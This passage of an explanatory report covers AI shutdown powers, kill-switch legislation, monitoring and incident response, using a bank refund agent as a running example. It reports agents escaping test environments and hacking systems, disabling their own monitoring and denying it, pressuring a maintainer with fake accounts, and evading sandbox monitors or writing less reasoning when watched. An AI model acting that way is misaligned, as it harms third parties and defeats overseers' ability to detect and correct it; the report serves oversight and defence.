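A stop can also change how people behave. The best evidence comes from stock exchanges, which halt trading after large falls to give investors time to think. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither of these halts applies from 3:25 pm onward. A 20% fall at any time of day ends trading for the day.

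Critics expect a "magnet effect", in which investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt rush to sell as prices approach the threshold, and so trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, models this effect mathematically. In the model, volatility rises sharply near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. A halt hurts investors who trade to share risk but can restrain irrational speculation, so whether investors are worse off overall in the model depends on why they trade.

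China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after 7%. On the first trading day of the year, prices reached the second threshold within minutes of the end of the first halt. Three days later, prices reached both thresholds in less than 15 minutes of trading. The authorities then suspended the rules. The halts may not have been the only cause of the falls, since investors also expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end.

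The American halts of March 2020 went better. Trading stopped at the 7% threshold on four days, and on none of them did the index go on to reach 13%. It closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, which was below the halt level on three of the four days, so the halts didn't end the selling. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges run the halts themselves, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without them.

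This evidence is too limited to show whether halts calm investors in general, but it suggests leaving a wide gap between thresholds. In China, the threshold for ending the day's trading was only two percentage points above the threshold for a short pause, compared with 13 points in the United States.

Customers can't see the bank's refund count, so they have no reason to hurry as it approaches 30. Announcing that refunds might soon pause would give them a reason to hurry, and a notice about a delay may lead customers to file the same claim twice. Fraudsters could also find the threshold by trial and error and stay just below it. The bank should therefore keep its thresholds confidential, tell waiting customers that their claims are safe and they needn't file again, and rely on the per-customer spending limits to catch slow fraud.

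## Deciding who can order a shutdown and how far it reaches

The bank can halt its own refund agent, but so can other organisations. The developer can stop running the model, a cloud company can disconnect the servers, and a government may be able to order either of them to do so. Any of these would stop the bank's refunds, and most would also disrupt companies unconnected to the fault.

### Levels of intervention

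Feldgoise and colleagues sort emergency shutdowns by level, meaning the part of the technology where someone intervenes. Each level has at least one owner with the technical control to carry out an order, and that owner isn't always the company that built the model. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. On a network, for example, a provider can block one IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet) or disconnect many. The table below lists the likely owners and bystanders for a system like the bank's.

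| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who can carry it out | Bystanders of a broad action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Suspend one account | Cut off every user | Developer; the bank for its own customers | Every business that uses the model |
| Harness | Block one agent's harness | Block a harness product everywhere | Whoever runs or supplies the harness | Other companies that use the product |
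| Network | Block one IP address | Disconnect many addresses | Network or cloud provider | Unrelated services at those addresses |
| Computing infrastructure | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | Cloud company or data-centre operator | Everyone whose software runs there |

To block one user without affecting others, a developer needs to know which requests come from that user. Suppose one of the bank's customers tries to make the agent write malicious software. All 20,000 daily conversations reach the developer under the bank's key, so a developer that can't tell the customers apart may have to suspend the whole bank. If the bank attaches an anonymous customer number to each request, the developer can block only that number.

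Feldgoise and colleagues suggest responding to a malicious user of a commercial model by blocking IP addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking harnesses or disconnecting chips. Suspending the account is usually the best first step. Blocking an IP address may also block many other people in the same office or on the same mobile network, and the attacker can switch to another address. Disconnecting a chip makes little sense unless the attacker has rented it, because one chip normally serves many customers.

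An agent that has left its intended environment is harder to stop, especially if its deployer doesn't know it has left. For example, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it in the summer of 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents.

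If the escaped agent's model still runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut the agent off by refusing its requests. Programs the agent has already installed on other machines would keep running until the owners of those machines removed them. If the agent had copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a rented server, the developer couldn't stop that copy. A cloud company or network provider would have to cut it off, and might disconnect other customers too.

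No one can order a shutdown until someone notices a problem. The preamble to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents that worked to hack other companies, in some instances undetected for months. In those cases, earlier detection would have helped much more than a faster shutdown order.

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

In response, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would cover companies that offer a powerful AI system to others through a hosted service or similar channel and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill would probably cover the bank's supplier, but it would not cover the bank, because the bank's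 refund agent earns far less than $500 million a year.

If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the newest models would fall outside the bill, because a model released in June, for example, would have earned nothing in the previous year. The bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, and the Secretary could correct this problem in one of those updates.

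Covered companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Lieu's office describes a graduated response that starts with slowing a system down. The bill tells the Secretary only to consider requiring such steps, which include disabling one capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

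The Secretary could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
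- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is very broad because it requires no harm. An agent that closed refund claims without reading them to raise its count of closed claims would arguably qualify. The main limit on the Secretary is the requirement that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

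It is also unclear how well the list fits the two events the sponsors cite. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and GPT-5.6 Sol was being tested when it escaped. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the break-in at Hugging Face presumably counts.

The other event came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models (Small Wars Journal, *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down globally. Lieu's office attributes the order to the models' hacking abilities. The bill as written wouldn't have authorised a shutdown on that ground alone, because a dangerous ability isn't one of the four incidents.

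A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, for instance by inspecting the site. The company could face fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that earned $500 million a year from the system, a $20 million fine is about 15 times its daily revenue. For one that earned $50 billion, it is about 15% of a day's revenue, which such a company might choose to pay. But the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

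The bill was not law on 23 November 2026, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Feldgoise and colleagues also point to a Senate bill and another House proposal, from Representative Kean. Legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

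### California and the United Kingdom

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut down a model. SB 53 became law in 2025. According to a California Assembly analysis, a version of SB 53 from that year only required developers to disclose information about this ability. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) compares Newsom's September 2026 order with his veto of SB 1047.

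Newsom signed the order, N-9-26, on 18 September. It gave a state agency until 16 November to assess several possible changes to the law with national experts, but did not itself create a shutdown power. One of the possible changes was a "kill switch" for frontier models (the most advanced ones), with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations on 18 November that would make companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

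The federal bill does not require officials to give the company a chance to act first. Giving it that chance makes a wrongful order less likely, since the company usually knows its system best. But it also takes time, and officials would have to decide whether a company that disputes their diagnosis has refused to act. A statute would need to settle that question and whether a company could ask a court to suspend an order before carrying it out.

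The recommendations are not yet binding. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". By the state's own count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California, so a law there could reach much of the industry.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The quotation in the title refers to systems created in the United States. Britain's power over these is limited, since a British order can't directly stop a server in Texas. Britain could still order its own businesses, networks and data centres to cut off a foreign model. That would protect British users of the service, but not a British hospital that the model was attacking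 from abroad.

### The case for and against shutdown powers

Critics object most often to vague triggers. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that proposals leave unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. The federal bill specifies who decides, but its loss-of-control clause leaves the timing and justification almost entirely to the Secretary. Precise triggers are hard to set for unfamiliar incidents. The bank can stop its agent at 30 refunds in ten minutes because it knows what normal traffic looks like, whereas a government may face a kind of incident nobody has seen. One compromise would be for orders to expire after a few days unless renewed, but the bill contains no expiry date.

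Wrongful orders are a serious possibility. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement statute historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and that a federal judge found this was likely unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Under the federal bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. A failure to answer would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

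Supporters can reply that the government already shuts models down, with less procedure than the bill would require. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of his argument, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thinks the June order showed that the government has enormous power but no coherent legal framework for using it. Lieu also wants a "clear authority and process". This is a good argument for having a statute, but the bill would leave export-control law unchanged, so a future government could still use that law, which has fewer safeguards.

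The shutdown mechanism could also cause harm itself, as the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims in its headline. For example, an attacker could plausibly gain control of the switch and use it to disable hospitals or banks that rely on the model. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring two authorised people to confirm any broad shutdown, as banks do for large payments, though this would slow the response.

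Even a justified order can disrupt businesses that depend on the model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that backs the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust developers that can stop their systems. That trust may well help developers sell their models, but it wouldn't keep a hospital's scheduling system running during a shutdown. The bill's provision on backups and earlier versions would help more, if the Secretary chose to require them. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, which is the least disputed part of the bill.

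Downloadable models are the hardest to shut down because once people have copied a model's weights, each copy runs on its owner's machines and the developer cannot stop it. TechRound similarly says that a capability may already be "out in the wild" when a government orders a halt. The federal bill mainly targets hosted services, although the Secretary must consider how a company releases its weights when deciding whom to cover. Authorities could still go to the cloud companies that rent out the many chips needed to run the biggest models at scale, but they would have little hope of finding every small copy.

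### Preparing for the loss of a model supplier

A deployer can lose access to its model without having done anything wrong. The June order would have applied to the bank, a European company, even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Bankruptcy, a contract dispute or a long technical failure would also cut off access, so the preparation is worthwhile whether or not any of these bills passes.

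The bank should first work out what it could handle without any model. Answering 20,000 conversations a day at five minutes each would take about 208 full-time employees, which is unrealistic. Refunds matter more to customers than general questions, so suppose the bank trains ten people to handle them. They could process 960 of the 2,000 daily refunds at five minutes each. After a week, the longest that the federal bill's reconsideration could take, the backlog would be 7,280 refunds, worth about €291,000.

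Ordinary software can reduce that backlog. If half of all refunds were for simple double charges, customers could report them on a form, and a program could check the card record for two identical charges and refund one. The ten employees would then fall behind by only 40 refunds a day, or 280 a week.

The bank has several options for a replacement model, each suited to different causes:

| Backup | When it works | When it fails |
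|---|---|---|
| Earlier model from the same developer | An order covers only the newest models, as in June | The developer closes or loses its servers |
| Model from another developer | The first developer has a fault or receives an order | An order covers both, or both depend on the same cloud company |
| Downloadable model on the bank's own servers | Any developer withdraws its service | The model is too weak for the work, or the bank can't run it securely |
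| Forms, simple software and staff | No model is available | Demand exceeds what staff can handle |

Downloadable models are hard for a government to stop because they run independently, which also makes them a useful backup. But the bank itself would have to secure and maintain the model.

The bank should test whichever model it chooses on past claims before a switch is needed. Limits in the payment system will carry over unchanged, but filters and instructions tuned to the old model may not work as well with the new one. For the first days after a switch, the bank could therefore lower its approval threshold from €200 to €100 if it has enough staff to review the extra cases.

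A contract can require the supplier to keep earlier versions available for a fixed period and to tell the bank about any shutdown order. The bank shouldn't count on a warning, though, because an emergency order may take effect within hours. It should keep its own copies of the agent's instructions, test cases and logs, and a list of whom to call at the developer, the cloud company and the payment provider.

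The bank should also rehearse switching to the backup, for instance by disconnecting the main model for an hour on a quiet morning every three months. Staff would then find out how long the backup takes to start and whether anyone's password for it has expired. They should also check for half-finished refunds, as they should after any abrupt stop.

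## Monitoring the system and responding to incidents

An automatic stop or a shutdown order helps only after a person or a system has detected a fault. The payment system can count refunds, but it can't detect a misleading reply or one about the wrong customer. To find those, the bank has to keep records, have people read some conversations, and use software to check the rest.

### What to log

The bank's log should let an investigator reconstruct any refund from the customer's first message to the payment.

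| Record | What the bank can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every message and tool result the model received | Find a planted instruction |
| Every tool call, with its amount and outcome | Trace payments and recover them |
| Versions of the model, instructions and scoring rule | Link a decline to a change |
| Decisions of filters and checks | Measure misses and false alarms |
| Who approved a refund, when, and how long the card record was on screen | Spot approvals without a real review |
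| The agent's written reasoning, if the developer supplies it | Work out why the agent acted |

The agent must not be able to edit this log. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post from the evaluation organisation METR, that systems that record and display an agent's work are security-critical. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence because current agents are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, but they may get better at it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

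The bank can store the log on a separate server that accepts new records from the agent but no changes or deletions. Rein also recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted input. A transcript could contain an instruction aimed at the model that reviews it, or code that changes what a human reviewer sees on screen.

A complete log includes customers' complaints and purchases. As Ansari notes, monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring how a company trains a model. The bank should mask card numbers, restrict who can read conversations, and set a date for deleting them, though not too early, because some faults are discovered only months later. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which would be a sensible minimum for the refund agent too.

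### Sampling conversations for review

Suppose a system has 20,000 conversations a day, a fault affects 0.5% of them, or 100 a day, and employees read 200 chosen at random each day. Each conversation they read has a 99.5% chance of being free of the fault, so the chance that all 200 are free of it is 0.995^200, or about 37%. That gives the employees a 63% chance of finding at least one case on the first day. Over three days, the chance of missing the fault falls to 0.37^3, or about 5%, and by then it has affected about 300 conversations.

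This assumes that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognised it only half the time, they would need six days to reach 95%. At three minutes per conversation, 200 reviews a day take ten hours, so the bank needs more than one full-time reviewer.

If the bank reviews 3,000 conversations, which would take 15 days, and finds no faults, the 3/n rule used for Utah's prescriptions suggests that the fault rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 20 faulty conversations a day, which may be acceptable for clumsy wording but not for disclosing purchases to strangers.

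Random sampling is poor at finding rare faults. Suppose the agent revealed personal data in one conversation in 10,000, which is twice a day. Reviewers would have a 2% chance of finding a case on any given day and would need about 150 days to have a 95% chance. Software that searches every reply for names and card details is a much better way to find that fault.

The bank can also sample more heavily where it expects faults. Suppose 1,000 conversations a day end in a refusal, and all 100 faulty ones are among them. Reviewing 20 of these refusals at random would have an 88% chance of finding the fault, compared with 63% for reviewing 200 from all conversations. The bank could also target conversations that led to a complaint and refunds just under the €200 threshold. It should still keep part of the sample random, because targeted reviews can miss faults nobody anticipated, and only the random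 part gives a fair estimate of the overall rate.

### Detecting a decline after a change

Small declines in quality are hard to detect from a sample. Suppose 1% of the old model's conversations contained an error and 2% of the new model's do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the bank would need about 2,300 reviews from before the change and 2,300 from after it. At 200 reviews a day, the second set takes nearly 12 days, during which the new model makes about 2,300 more errors than the old one would have. Detecting an increase from 1% to 5% would take only about 280 reviews from each period.

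The bank can reduce the damage by giving the new model only 1,000 conversations a day at first and drawing all 200 reviews from those. The reviews would take just as long, but the model would make only about 115 extra errors in that time.

Checking every case reveals a change in the number of mistakes faster than checking a sample. The program that compares refunds with card records catches about 15 of the 20 mistaken refunds on a normal day. If mistakes doubled, it would catch about 30, and chance alone would produce a count that high only about once in six or seven years. The bank would notice the change within a day, but only for mistakes the program can detect.

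Another method is to keep a few hundred past claims with known correct decisions and run the agent on them every night, with the payment tool disconnected. A drop in the score suggests that the model, the instructions or the tools have changed, even if the developer didn't announce the change. The test won't reveal a change in the customers. If fraudsters invent a new kind of false claim, the agent will still score well on the older claims, so staff have to keep adding recent cases. They should also retest the monitoring software after each change of model.

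### Automated monitors

Software can read all 20,000 conversations. For agents, this software is now often a second language model that checks a record of the first one's work for signs that something is wrong. Depending on the result, the system allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for the degree to which such evidence reveals what a system is doing.

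A monitor can read the agent's actions, its reasoning, or both. The reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is the text that many models write while working out what to do. When the agent splits the €260 hotel refund into two orders of €130, the actions alone might be innocent, since the hotel could have cancelled two nights separately. But if the agent had written in its reasoning that a single refund would have to wait for approval, the monitor would have good reason to raise an alarm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

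However, reasoning can mislead a monitor, which is why Anthropic withholds the agent's reasons from Claude Code's filter. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified attacks on real people by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. A monitor that accepted such a justification would let the attack through. The bank could run two monitors, one that reads only actions and one that also reads the reasoning, and investigate if either raises an alarm. It would first have to ask the developer for access to the full reasoning, since some developers show customers only a summary.

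The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well monitoring works on new models before their release. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change, and warned that its foundations could weaken. AISI followed this up in December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

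One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

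AISI also had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

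OpenAI reports a similar trend in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, describing a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Models may also behave differently when there are signs that they are being monitored. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they had information about a monitor.

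AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The bank is better placed than a company whose agents write software, because every refund leaves a record in a payment system that the agent doesn't control. The bank should rely mainly on these records and treat the agent's written reasoning as additional evidence for as long as it remains informative.

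### Containing an incident and preserving the evidence

If a reviewer at the bank finds a reply that lists a stranger's purchases, the bank has to contain the fault, preserve the records, notify the people affected, repair the damage and learn from what happened, roughly in that order.

Containing an incident means preventing further harm before anyone knows the cause. If an automatic stop hasn't halted the agent, an employee has to, and this can be the slowest step. Rein cites an OpenAI case in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. In that time, the bank's agent would make about 208 refunds, worth €8,333 in total. The bank can shorten this delay by letting the employee on duty stop the agent without asking a manager.

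Staff should then suspend any automatic deletion and copy the logs, the agent's instructions and the version numbers before they change anything, since a hurried repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Halting the agent and cancelling its keys leave the system itself intact, so staff can contain an incident and still preserve the evidence.

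### Notifying others, and the legal deadlines

The EU and California both set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to a public authority. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents with high-risk systems. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" with frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | Article 73 of the EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
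|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a frontier model |
| To whom | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Examples of what counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | Death or injury from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk |
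| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Applies from | In practice December 2027, with the high-risk rules | January 2026 |

Article 73 and SB 53 both set 15-day reporting deadlines, but for very different events. Article 73 could cover a hiring system that discriminated against applicants, even if nobody was injured, whereas SB 53 mainly covers death, injury and catastrophe. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, with 15 days as the outer limit. It may send an incomplete report first.

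Both deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors badly can report months after the harm and still be on time. Neither law is likely to cover the refund agent. If the agent disclosed a customer's purchases, the bank would instead have to follow EU data protection law, which requires notifying the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

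### The Medicare portal breach

A breach in Australia shows how delays accumulate when no one has prepared a route for incident reports. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. It hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

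| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |

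Most of the delay came before OpenAI detected the breach, which it found only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It then took at least 29 days to tell the agency. Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and sat unread for almost 36 hours. A phone call to the agency's security chief would have avoided that, and the agency could have had someone watching the inbox around the clock.

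OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The delay was still dangerous because the agent had entered without a private account or password, and for 83 days the agency didn't know that others might get in the same way. Hollingworth (2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach, according to Kobie (2026). The government set up a taskforce and now has another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

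A 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But Article 73 and SB 53 probably would not have required a report, since the breach happened outside the EU and apparently injured nobody. Under both laws, reports also go to a public authority in the EU or California, which may not be the organisation that has to fix the vulnerability. The bank should therefore keep its own list of whom to warn, including its developer and payment provider, and agree on urgent contacts in advance. A fault in 0.5% of its conversations would affect about 8,300 of them in 83 days, compared with 300 if reviewers found it on the third day.

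### Repairing the damage and learning from it

A repair has to deal with both the cause and the people already affected. If the agent looked up customers by name and confused two of them, the bank should make it search by account number. The bank should also search the old logs for every lookup that returned the wrong record, tell the affected customers, and add the case to its nightly tests to catch the fault if it returns.

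AISI's handling of its own incident is a useful model. In July 2026, it discovered that agents in its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

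AISI paused its riskiest tests and published an incident report on 4 August. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute committed to tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of its test design, and resumed most of the work about two months later. In October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in AISI's simulated repeats, the model often attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models, so switching suppliers would not have been enough to fix the problem.

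AISI publicly acknowledged that it had deliberately given the agents internet access. An organisation that denies a failure, as some do, loses much of the chance to learn from it.

### What drug safety and aviation can teach

Medicine and aviation have collected incident reports for decades. After a drug goes on sale, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to a regulator or the manufacturer. In the EU, manufacturers must pass on serious cases within 15 days and others within 90. Analysts then look for drugs that appear with a particular symptom more often than other drugs do. A single report rarely proves that the drug caused the symptom, but a cluster of reports helps researchers decide what to investigate.

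Most side effects never reach these systems. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% went unreported. In the general-practice studies that allowed a comparison, the median unreported share was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. If the bank's customers reported only 6% of faults, a fault affecting 100 conversations a day would produce about six complaints a day, which a busy complaints team could easily treat as unrelated.

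The number of reports also depends on publicity. If a newspaper wrote about the bank's agent, complaints could triple without any change in the agent's error rate. Complaints are useful for discovering unexpected kinds of failure, but the random sample is better for estimating how common they are.

Aviation has concentrated on making it safe for people to report incidents. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports and has no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can penalize violations, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it didn't involve an accident or a crime.

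Even with such protection, aviation's reporting systems probably miss many incidents. NASA interviewed thousands of pilots by telephone in the early 2000s. The Associated Press reported in 2007, citing an anonymous source familiar with the results, that the pilots described at least twice as many near collisions and bird strikes as other government systems had recorded. The comparison depends on that source and on pilots' memories, but it is consistent with the medical evidence.

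The bank could separate collecting reports from punishing people in the same way. No log will clearly show that an employee approved 30 refunds without opening the card records, and the employee has every reason not to tell a manager. A small team outside the refund department could take such reports, remove the names and publish the changes it made in response. The bank would waive discipline for honest mistakes reported within ten days, but not for theft.

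## Telling people about the system and explaining its decisions

The bank's monitoring mostly finds the faults that the bank looks for. Customers can notice others, such as a refusal based on a refund they never received, but only if they know how the decision was made.

Organisations often use the word "transparency" for four different measures. A notice informs people that they are dealing with an AI system. A content label shows that software generated or altered a text, picture or recording. Documentation describes, for deployers and regulators, what a system can do and where it fails. Unlike a notice, an explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as why a machine refused a customer's claim.

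| Measure | Who receives it | Failure modes it can reduce | What has to happen before it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Customers | Over-trust; unfair decisions, if customers ask for a human review | The customer reads it and checks the answer |
| Content label | Anyone who sees the content | Over-trust; a little deliberate misuse | The publisher applies it and the viewer takes it into account |
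| Documentation | Deployers and regulators | Wrong output, decline after a change, over-trust by staff | Someone reads it and changes how the system works or what it is used for |
| Explanation | The person affected, or a reviewer | Unfair or unexplained decisions, wrong output | Someone spots the error and the bank corrects it |

None of the four stops a harmful action by itself. If a planted instruction makes the agent send €200 to a thief, the payment goes through no matter what the customer has read. Information prevents harm only if its reader understands it and has the time and power to act, which is why machine designers rank warnings last.

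### Notices and labels in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 50*, the text of that article of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, sets out four duties:

- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can read.
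- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by bodily features must tell the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

The bank is probably the provider of its refund agent, since it built the agent and runs it under its own name. The first duty would then fall on the bank, even though another company developed the model. Customers must get the notice by the start of their first conversation. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* advises reading the exception for obvious cases narrowly, so the bank shouldn't count on customers recognising a chatbot by its style. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

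A machine-readable mark lets software, such as a social network's, detect a generated video, but viewers can't see the mark. The Commission therefore doesn't let a deployer rely on the provider's hidden mark to disclose a deepfake. Viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without a special tool.

Marks on text are also weak when the text is short. One method makes the model choose slightly more often from a secret half of its vocabulary. Ordinary text would use that half about 50% of the time. If marked text uses it 60% of the time, a 200-word text contains about 120 such words instead of 100, and ordinary text would reach that count by chance only about once in 350 times. A marked 20-word reply contains about 12 such words instead of 10, and ordinary text reaches 12 about a quarter of the time. Such a mark would therefore be little help in identifying the bank's typical one-line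 reply, and rewording a longer text can remove it.

### Undisclosed political videos in 2026

The 2026 midterm elections in the United States show how labelling works when the rules are loose. No federal rule covers the use of AI in politics (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to 11 October, with more than $137 million spent on them. More than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

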